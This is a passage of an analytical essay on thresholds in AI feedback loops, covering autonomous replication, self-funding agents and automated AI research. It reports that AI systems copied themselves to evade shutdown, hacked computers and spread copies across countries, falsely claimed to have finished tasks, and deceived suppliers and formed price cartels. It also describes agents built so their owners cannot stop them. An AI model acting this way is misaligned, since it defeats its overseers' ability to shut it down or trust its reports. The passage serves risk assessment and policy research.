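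The steep approach can also provide a warning. The amplification is 1/(1−k), so its inverse, 1−k, falls to zero as k reaches 1. Fermi's team used a similar relationship. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, explains that the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile each night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. From this they calculated a quantity that fell towards zero as the pile approached its critical size. They plotted it against the number of layers and extended the line to zero to find the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself.

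The physicists needed the measurements because earlier experiments on smaller structures had led them to underestimate the gain. The pile reached critical size at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. They avoided accidentally crossing the threshold by checking their progress daily and keeping neutron-absorbing strips in the pile as they built.

Fermi's team could add one layer, wait for the neutron level to settle and then decide whether to add another. An AI developer could try something similar by measuring how much its systems amplify a given amount of human research. But if its staff, computers and models all change every month, it can't pause to take a clean measurement.

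### Slow growth above the threshold

When the gain is just above 1, growth can be too slow to notice. At a gain of 1.01, output per round takes about 70 rounds to double, which is more than 17 years if each round lasts three months and ten weeks if each lasts a day. The length of a round, known as the generation time, therefore matters as much as the gain.

The pile is an example of this too. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, when a control rod was one centimetre beyond its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double. It was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission are "delayed". They emerge later, as the fragments of split nuclei decay, while the rest, called prompt neutrons, emerge at once. In Fermi's experiment, the gain from prompt neutrons alone was 0.9946, so the reaction could sustain itself only with the help of the delayed ones,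 and their delay slowed its growth. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had had a gain of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as in Fermi's experiment at the same value of k.

A reactor therefore has a second threshold, where the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* puts it only 0.65% beyond the first. Operators have time to push the control rods back in between the two thresholds, but past the second the reaction grows too fast for them to respond. The second threshold therefore matters more for safety, although the reaction starts to sustain itself at the first.

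Feedback loops in AI may take very different amounts of time to complete a cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contrasts a new generation of chip-making machinery, which takes decades to develop, with better training methods, which take months, and changes to the software around a model, which can take seconds. It predicts that the fastest loops will soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of the system. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario depends instead on an AI being able to gain a great deal from new software and existing computers before it needs new factories.

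Generation times may also shrink as AI improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems make computers faster. If the first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This could not happen in a real loop if every cycle takes some minimum time, but growth could still become very fast. The article suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

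### Measuring a gain near 1

A rule that applied at a gain of 1 would require someone to measure the gain. Suppose one loop has a gain of 0.95 and another 1.05. After four rounds, the first produces 81% of what it produced at the start and the second produces 122%. This difference is easy to see if the measurements are exact and nothing else has changed.

Suppose researchers can estimate the gain in a single round with a standard error of 0.2. They would have to average 16 independent estimates to reduce the error to 0.05, which would put the two loops two standard errors apart. At one estimate per three-month round, this would take four years, and the gain would have to stay constant throughout.

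Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a loop that starts small can sustain itself. If each patient infects an average of 1.1 people, with the number varying randomly (following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts), an outbreak that begins with one patient still dies out about 82% of the time. A single outbreak that dies out is therefore poor evidence that the gain is below 1.

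*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds the same problem in models of AI research. Behaviour near the threshold is "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences, and measures of intelligence are rough. Researchers also can't determine later growth from a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. A measured value above the threshold is some evidence of an explosion, but returns may fall afterwards.

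*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* treats this uncertainty as a reason to stop early. In an imaginary dialogue, one speaker sees no reason to worry about adding bricks while scientists cannot agree on where the danger begins. The other replies that the scientists' disagreement shows how little they understand, which is a reason to stop adding bricks. When the first speaker argues that every such process eventually reaches a limit, the second answers that the limit may be high enough to kill everyone nearby.

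If this reasoning is right, the line should go well below the threshold, but the mathematics does not determine how far below. A cautious government might choose an estimated gain of 0.5 and a bolder one 0.8. A real break therefore justifies having a line but does not fix its exact place.

### A threshold that can move

The gain depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. Suppose an infected person meets ten people a day for five days and has a 3% chance of infecting each. The gain is 10 × 5 × 0.03, or 1.5. If people halve their contacts, it falls to 0.75, although the virus is the same. The Chicago team could likewise push the pile below its threshold by inserting any one of the neutron-absorbing strips.

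The gain of a feedback loop involving AI depends partly on its surroundings, including the price of computing power, the supply of chips and the strength of other people's defences. An unchanged model could have a gain below 1 at release and above 1 a year later because computing had become cheaper. Inspectors enforcing a line based on gain would therefore need to monitor these conditions as well as the model.

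This dependence gives people ways to bring the gain back down, for instance by improving security or restricting the supply of chips. But Yudkowsky points out that the comparison with the pile is limited, because an AI pursuing a goal might find a way round an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium does not try to push the control rod back out.

Growth can also lower the gain by exposing a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of all the links in a loop, so one weakening link can bring the whole loop below its threshold. Suppose a job consists of two processes of ten hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, but another tenfold speedup cuts it only to 10.1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which a loop sustains its own acceleration for a while and then stops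 doing so. A developer might therefore cross the line and later fall back below it.

Three loops in AI are candidates for this sort of break. In autonomous replication, the gain would be the number of new working copies each copy of an agent creates before someone shuts it down. For an agent that pays its own costs, it would be how much the agent earns per dollar spent. In automated research, it would be the further improvement that each improvement in AI makes possible. In each case, a gain above 1 would change the loop's long-run outcome, though people might not notice when the gain passes 1.

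## Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is the most like an epidemic of the three candidate loops, with copies of an AI agent in place of infected people. Researchers usually discuss a wider ability, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which means that an agent can fund, install and maintain copies of itself and adapt when circumstances change.

The mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could replicate itself. Thousands of researchers and industry leaders endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which warned about systems that copy and improve themselves. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 put replication without human approval on their list of red lines. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that by then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all placed self-replication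 at the highest level in their risk guidelines.

Replication appealed as a bright line partly because it is hard to limit the harm from an agent that pays for its own machines and runs on them unsupervised. Replication also seems easy to recognise, since a copy is either running or not.

### Wijk's threshold

In 2023 Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals (a group that tested AI models and later became METR), tried to describe the level of ability at which replication becomes a serious concern. He imagined an agent in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, some money, and a copy of its own software and weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The agent meets the threshold if it can fund and create copies of itself without help and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". It has to earn more than it spends, use the surplus to get computing power, and run copies of itself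 on that hardware. Each copy should have roughly the same resources as the original so that it can repeat the process.

Nobody can test in a laboratory whether an agent would really evade shutdown or accumulate billions of dollars. Wijk therefore made four simplifying assumptions:

- The agent only has to go from one copy to a few, and the tester assumes that it could go on to make many.
- It only has to be plausibly able to withstand people who are trying to stop it.
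- It only has to cope with ordinary changes in the world, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks.
- Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, the tester assumes generally favourable conditions.

All four make the threshold easier to reach than real replication, so a line there would tend to come early.

Wijk offered the definition as a rough attempt, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting, and admitted that it lacks "legibility and reproducibility". Applying it would be expensive and involve many tricky judgment calls, so two competent teams could disagree about the same model. He suggested replacing it in practice with a fixed set of well-specified tasks. A developer could promise, for example, never to train a model that could complete half of them. That would be a bright line, though it would only stand in for the threshold Wijk cared about. If a model did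 worryingly well on the tasks, he wanted a deeper investigation and, ideally, a new set of tasks.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from the same year, used a similar substitute. It defined "early signs" of self-replication ability as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. A reader objected to using the score as the definition, because a model that scores 40% would then lack the ability by definition, even if the testers had failed to bring it out.

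### What counts as a copy

In December 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that two AI systems had already crossed the red line. They used models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). They gave each model software for operating a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same machine, and did not intervene. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate running copy with the same functions as the original. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused.

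Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. But a single success is enough to show that a system can do something, so how replication is defined matters more than the sample size. Each agent started in the folder that held its own weights, on a machine with room for a second copy. It didn't have to obtain the weights, pay for computing or avoid anyone who wanted to stop it. In some earlier runs, agents copied themselves to a second machine, though it was on the same local network.

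Other definitions would lead to different conclusions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, requires an agent to place a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The table applies this definition, the Fudan team's and Wijk's to four cases.

| Case | Pan and colleagues | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Wijk |
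|---|---|---|---|
| A model starts a second copy of itself on the same machine | Yes | No | No |
| A model copies itself to another machine, where its owner soon deletes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model installs a different company's model on another machine | No | No | No |
| A model pays for new machines, copies itself there, copes with change and withstands attempts to stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

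The definitions all describe a capability, and an agent can meet any of them without acting on its own initiative. A rule against copying without permission concerns behaviour instead.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench* (April 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on parts of the replication process rather than the whole. It identified four abilities that an agent would need to replicate outside a laboratory: obtaining its weights, getting itself running on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping its access to those machines without coming back under human control. It measured these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families (the institute's announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65). The tests took place in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

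The institute tested seven leading models, and none could do everything on the list. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 of the 20. Models were good at using the websites of computing providers, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that current models posed no immediate threat of autonomous replication but that this could change rapidly.

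RepliBench was more lenient than the Fudan trials in one respect, because it measured whether a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, while the Fudan team reported the success rate of single attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But RepliBench covered far more of what replication in the outside world would involve.

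The two results are therefore compatible. The Fudan trials show that some models can make a working copy of themselves under easy conditions. RepliBench supports the claim that a model which can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate in the wild. The AI Security Institute did not claim that a model which could do all of them would be able to replicate. It also saw models claim to have finished tasks on which they had done nothing, or refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so the RepliBench scores may understate what the models could do.

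The choice of models explains part of the difference too. The Fudan team needed open-weight models because a copy of an agent based on a closed model still depends on the developer's servers and stops working when the developer switches them off. Obtaining the weights of an open-weight model is no obstacle. A developer could therefore move a model much closer to the line by publishing its weights, without changing what the model can do.

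Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared RepliBench with a larger study by the Fudan group. They found opposing results in the two studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, and newer results have appeared.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

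The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were strongest in the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They still struggled to get copies running on new machines and to keep them there.

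An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages and no retries would complete all four only 13% of the time, so an average of 60% across separate tests doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. A real agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. The AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate or would try to. As Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* noted, the institute had no evidence at that point of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

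The larger Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), described cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. These cases are close to spontaneous attempts, but they are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use because the researchers built the scenario to see whether this would happen.

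In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, reported that AI agents had broken into other computers and left working copies of themselves there. The group's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), concludes that open-weight models can already complete the whole process against simple targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

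The 81% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which has no access to its own weights, so the researchers had it install Alibaba's Qwen instead. Under the definitions in the table above, that is not self-replication. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a Croatian news report, gives rates of 19% for a large Qwen model and 33% for a smaller one, both of which copied themselves. After a single instruction, one Qwen agent spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

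Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from its measured times and success rates. In one scenario, an agent produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an endless supply of equally easy targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. The computers in the experiments had weak defences, and the agents knew which ones to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected even moderate monitoring in a real company to make a large difference, because transferring 100 gigabytes to every new machine is very easy to notice.

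Smaller models would reduce that problem. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with models small enough to run on cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger open model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if their past rate of improvement continued.

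They thought such a replicator would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central place to switch it off, but that its numbers might take days to double. At one doubling every three days, a thousandfold increase takes a month, whereas the same increase takes about nine hours in Palisade's simulation. As in a nuclear reactor, the time per generation largely determines whether anyone can respond.

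### Copying, surviving and adapting

"Replication" in these studies covers three abilities that may arrive at different times. An agent may be able to copy itself but not keep the copies running, or keep them running for a while but not adapt when defenders change their methods.

Copying shows little sign of a natural break. Ordinary malicious software has copied itself for decades, as O'Reilly pointed out. In the larger Fudan study, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, and the success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues did find what looks like a threshold, since only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, copied themselves successfully. But they gave each model ten trials, and a system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten and being recorded as unable to replicate.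 The apparent threshold could therefore be partly a product of the number of trials, like some of the jumps in the debate over emergent abilities.

Whether a population of AI copies survives does depend on a threshold. Suppose each copy makes a new one every four days on average. If defenders delete copies after an average of two days, each copy leaves half a successor on average and the population dies out, but if they take eight days, each leaves two and the population grows. The threshold is four days, when each copy leaves one successor on average, so which side of it a given model falls on depends on how quickly defenders act.

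Defenders may also be unable to remove every copy. If a clean-up eliminates 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 double every three days, they will number 10,000 again in about 20 days. Defenders would have to repeat the clean-up indefinitely, find the last copies, or make the environment permanently less hospitable to them.

Survival is the hardest of the three to test. A researcher can safely watch an agent start a copy in a sealed environment, but can't responsibly release one to see whether people can get rid of it. Uuk and colleagues argue that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible research may never produce evidence that applies well to real conditions. Outsiders might then have no reliable way to verify that a model had crossed this line until copies were already spreading.

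Adaptation comes in degrees. The Fudan group's systems sometimes managed to copy themselves to machines with missing software, restricted networks or too little storage. Finding a new source of income or keeping up with defenders who study each failure would take much more adaptability. A more adaptable population would last longer and might become more dangerous over time, but no experiment has identified a level of adaptability at which containment suddenly becomes impossible.

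### Whether replication is a point of no return

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (ARA), a 2024 piece by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argued that agents with full ARA in the wild would be beyond a point of no return. Segerie reasoned that once people have widely shared a capable open model, nobody can delete every copy. Shutting down the internet would cripple the supply of food and other essentials, and it might still fail, because the agent could spread again from a single surviving copy. Over time, selection would favour the copies that were best at preserving themselves. He gave a 60% chance that this would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

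His claim depends on full adaptation, including the ability to hide and resist shutdown. He expected early versions to be "very dumb" and thought people could probably stop them if they caused enough disruption. He also did not expect the first agents capable of ARA to kill everyone.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with the opposite view. He argued that rogue agents would have to operate at the margins of society and constantly evade detection. To remain relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would attract the police. Superintelligent systems might manage all this, but among systems of roughly human ability, he worried much more about the millions that people would deliberately deploy, including for sensitive work such as AI research. In his account,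 researchers originally introduced ARA mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly correlates with other dangers, and people later mistook it for a threat in its own right.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, took a position in between. He agreed that ARA was not very compelling as a threat by itself, but thought that ruling it out was a fairly natural way to rule out most direct danger from a model. An agent that could replicate would need only moderate skill at improving itself to become alarming, and testers would find it hard to show that it lacked that skill. He also worried that if governments tried to slow AI development, rogue agents might continue it anyway. He guessed that powerful AI systems in the wild might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

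Ngo accepted that ruling out ARA would exclude most danger, but said this was because ARA is a low bar. Most people could do many of the tasks involved, such as buying computing power, whereas the threats he found plausible require hacking at or above expert level. Greenblatt thought an agent would need to be a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that Greenblatt was probably right but stood by his general point. Ngo also argued that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrain rogue agents.

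Wijk defended a narrower claim. He expected rogue agents of roughly human ability to be difficult to eliminate completely, even if governments made a concerted effort, and noted that insurgencies and hacker networks have historically been hard to eradicate. He did not argue that replication alone would let the agents take over, and he thought the world could keep them away from most advanced chips. Another participant doubted that there would be a concerted effort to eliminate them, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AI systems at only about 60%, since people might tolerate agents that seemed harmless.

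Much of the disagreement is about which outcome would be irreversible. Agents might become impossible to eradicate, as some infectious diseases have, but remain too weak to threaten human control. Wijk's argument supports the claim that eradication could become impossible. Segerie's conclusion also requires the surviving agents to gain power faster than people's defences improve, and Ngo objects to that step. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle this point, and the later experiments on copying do not settle it either.

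If Ngo and Greenblatt are both right, ARA works better as an early warning than as a marker of where danger begins. A developer has good grounds for confidence in a model that clearly can't replicate, but learns much less about how dangerous a model is from finding that it can. Segerie supposed Ngo might find ARA "a bit early" as a line, but called it "one of the last arbitrary red lines before everything accelerates" and argued that people need a red line before AI reaches human level.

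Some organisations that once used replication as a threshold have since given it less prominence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that "past versions" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed it as a capability requiring safeguards. METR, the successor to the group where Wijk proposed his definition, also chose not to prioritise a specific replication threshold, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary of METR's analysis. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents, but decided to focus on measuring adaptation and general autonomy.

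## AI agents that pay their own costs

Of the abilities that make up ARA, paying for computing is the easiest to quantify. Segerie's test was whether an agent could earn enough, continuously and without help, to rent a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. If a GPU rents for $1 an hour, the agent must earn $1 an hour. Segerie expected that if an agent could do this, the number of agents would grow roughly exponentially, possibly with a sudden start. He thought the number would probably level off, but that the agents might then persist like an endemic virus.

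Segerie's test is accounting break-even, the point at which income covers costs. This is a candidate for a natural line because an agent needs a sponsor to keep paying its bills only while its income is below that point.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent costs $1.00 an hour to run and earns $1.20, so it saves 20 cents an hour. If starting a copy costs $100, the agent can afford one after 500 hours, or about three weeks. If every copy does the same, the number of agents doubles about every three weeks, reaching four after six weeks and about a thousand after seven months.

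The copies then compete for the same work. If clients will spend at most $1,000 an hour in total, a thousand agents earn an average of $1.00 an hour each, just enough to cover their costs, and growth stops. If the price of computing halves, the same market can support two thousand agents.

As with other feedback loops, little changes right at the break-even point. If running an agent costs $1 an hour, one that earns $1.01 an hour needs 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, to save $100, and one that earns $0.99 takes just as long to use up a $100 reserve.

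Breaking even is also not enough for the population to grow. If websites close every agent's accounts after 400 hours, each agent will have made a profit every hour but saved only $80, which is too little to replace itself.

### Stages of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent enters a "qualitatively different regime" once it can earn money and turn it into computing power, because it could then keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. The paper counts an agent as self-funding when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue and C is its operating cost over the same period. C includes running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures. It excludes training the model, so an agent can break even without recovering what someone else paid to train it.

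The paper describes four levels:

- **Level 1.** The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computers and money.
- **Level 2.** The agent controls its own funds and breaks even. It still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- **Level 3.** The agent can set up copies elsewhere and pass its keys and memory on to them. Its line survives if new copies start faster than people take them down.
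- **Level 4.** The agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

An agent would therefore break even before it became hard to stop. Qu and colleagues see several obstacles to breaking even. Small errors build up over long jobs, agents that modify themselves may lose abilities they had, and no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together. In an earlier version of the paper, they also note that websites ban automated accounts and that attackers can trick agents into sending them money. They argue that an agent can still survive on one narrow kind of work, or on occasional good periods, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable.

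### What agents have earned

The Automaton project is an open attempt to build such an agent. *Automaton*, Conway Research's February 2026 description of its project, sums up the principle as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent a new machine, put money in a copy's wallet and leave the copy to run. The software's built-in rules forbid fraud and theft, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money.

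TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview from that month in which the project's creator claimed that thousands of agents were already running and that they could use up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. This figure measures spending, and Conway Research's description gives no earnings. The software also lets a creator top up an agent's balance, so a running automaton may not be paying its own costs. The agents also depend on people, because they get their models and payment services through the makers' closed platform, for a fee, according to an article from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

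Simulated businesses give firmer numbers. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the standard version, where the agent has no rivals.

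Neither figure shows whether the agent would cover its costs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that each run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output and that the agent's instructions list a price of $100 per million. At that price, the output alone costs $6,000 to $10,000 a year. That is close to the best balances, so a change in the price of tokens could decide whether the business breaks even.

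Earnings also depend on what an agent is willing to do. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but did much worse on Vending-Bench. The next model the company reported on, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, went back to deceiving suppliers and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A developer could therefore move a model below break-even by making it more honest, and a less scrupulous user might reverse the change.

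Real shops add complications that a simulation leaves out. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money at first, partly because of ill-judged discounts, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. By August, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were managing seven real vending machines, and people were paid to restock them. An agent that hires people can still fund itself if its revenue covers their pay along with its other costs.

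The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% in less than a year. The average project was worth $632.60, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Multiplying the success rate by this average gives a rough idea of what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid the full human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

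| Agent | Success rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The evaluators set the newer limits high enough that few projects would reach them, so actual costs were lower than the limits. Some agents may already cover their computing costs on these figures. Fable 5 would do so if it spent less than $100 per project on average. It succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 but had three times the budget, so the more capable model is not clearly more profitable.

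The calculation overstates what the agents would probably earn. Half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and if Fable 5 succeeded mainly on projects of about that value, its expected pay would be nearer $32. The index also leaves out work that involves direct contact with clients. An agent whose work was rejected five times out of six would soon struggle to find new clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to imply that an agent could do a whole job. In March 2026 Qu and colleagues cited the index as evidence that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks, but in April they cited it as evidence that agents struggled to earn consistently.

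*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* gives a much bleaker account of an attempt in the open market. Its writer, who claims to be an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day, reports earning $50 from a single contract. Two publishing sites closed the agent's accounts, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. It spent $1.25 an hour, close to Segerie's figure, and earned less than three cents an hour. Nobody has verified the story, and it ends with an appeal for money, so it serves only as an illustration. But the agent describes trouble getting hired and keeping accounts open, which the Remote Labor Index does not test.

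### Profitable agents with owners

A commenter on Segerie's piece argued that the first agents to pay their own costs would be owned by humans. An agent that can cover its costs can presumably earn a bit more, and somebody will want the profit. A company would start with an ordinary AI service, rent more computers as the service grew, let the agent learn from its results, and eventually let it set up new copies of itself. The company would keep the power to shut them down. The commenter found this more alarming in one respect, because there would be no red line at which to stop it.

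Qu and colleagues also expect the first self-funding agents to share their income with their developers. Some might use a common wallet that the developer can empty, and others might pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. Agents could therefore cross the break-even line while people still controlled them, without any change in how they ran at that point. Outsiders would need the company's accounts to know that an agent had crossed the line.

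The commenter expected owned agents to use up the opportunities as well. Competition from them would lower the price of AI services, or raise the price of computing, until the two were equal, leaving independent agents no profit to live on. The freelance market shows a hint of this pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 2.26 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, and a freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired. The study tracked human freelancers, so it shows only that the work agents might do for income is becoming more sensitive to price.

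Competition would not necessarily eliminate independent agents, because their costs and income may differ from a company's. An agent running on hacked computers, as in Palisade's experiments, pays no rent for them. One that commits fraud has income that a law-abiding company forgoes. And an agent without an owner can keep running at zero profit, whereas a company might shut down an agent that makes no money.

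### Prices, subsidies and danger

As with other lines based on gain, an unchanged agent can cross this one because computing gets cheaper. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as income. Donations from admirers could keep an agent running indefinitely, and so could a developer selling access to its model below cost. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents with their own wallets rely on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, whose buyers may be paying for the spectacle.

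The period over which earnings and costs are compared matters too. The same paper cites a man who reported that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Whether such an agent supports itself depends on later weeks, so a rule would need to set the period in advance.

Profit is also a poor guide to harm. An agent that designs logos for $1.20 an hour is self-funding and may be harmless, while one that a government funds to break into networks may be very dangerous and earn nothing. An agent that pays its own costs also still depends on people, who run the power stations and, for now, are most of its customers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a far stronger form of independence, in which AI systems could go on increasing their numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent,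 while Lee believes it might never happen.

### Losing the sponsor

The main reply is that independence from a sponsor matters however small the profit. A sponsor can shut down an ordinary agent by no longer paying for it, and the sponsor's budget limits how many copies can run. Both checks disappear once an agent covers its own costs. If the operator has vanished, courts also have no obvious person to hold responsible.

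How much this matters depends on how else the agent can be stopped. At Qu and colleagues' second level, the host can still switch it off. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that are harder to switch off. They buy computing from decentralised networks and use secure hardware to seal their own keys, so even the person who launched them cannot take their money or inspect them. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents of this kind, which issue tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. Some lines of agents have survived and others have died out.

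An agent can operate without a sponsor even if it doesn't break even. With $10,000 in a wallet that only it controls and costs of $1 an hour, it could run for nearly 14 months without earning anything. If an owner can empty a profitable agent's wallet, though, the owner can still cut it off. If the concern is whether an agent depends on anyone, a rule about who can freeze its money would address that more directly than a rule about profit. Qu and colleagues similarly propose attaching legal duties to an agent's funds so that authorities could freeze or seize them. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce if nobody else held the keys to the agent's wallet, so it would have to apply before anyone launched the agent.

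## Automated AI research: whether it would set off runaway growth

The idea that machines could set off runaway growth by improving themselves is older than Yudkowsky's comparison with the nuclear pile. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

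As Cunningham and colleagues point out, Good's conclusion that machines designing better machines would set off runaway growth doesn't follow. Each new machine may be a better designer than the last, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If a machine is twice as good at design and the remaining problems are three times as hard, progress slows down. Good treated two events as one, but they could happen years apart. The first is AI taking over the last research task from people. The second, which is the only one that makes growth run away, is AI's ability to do research starting to grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

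### A model of the loop

Most economic work on this question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do with it, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = constant × E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster rather than twice as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce a growth rate about 29% lower once S has doubled.

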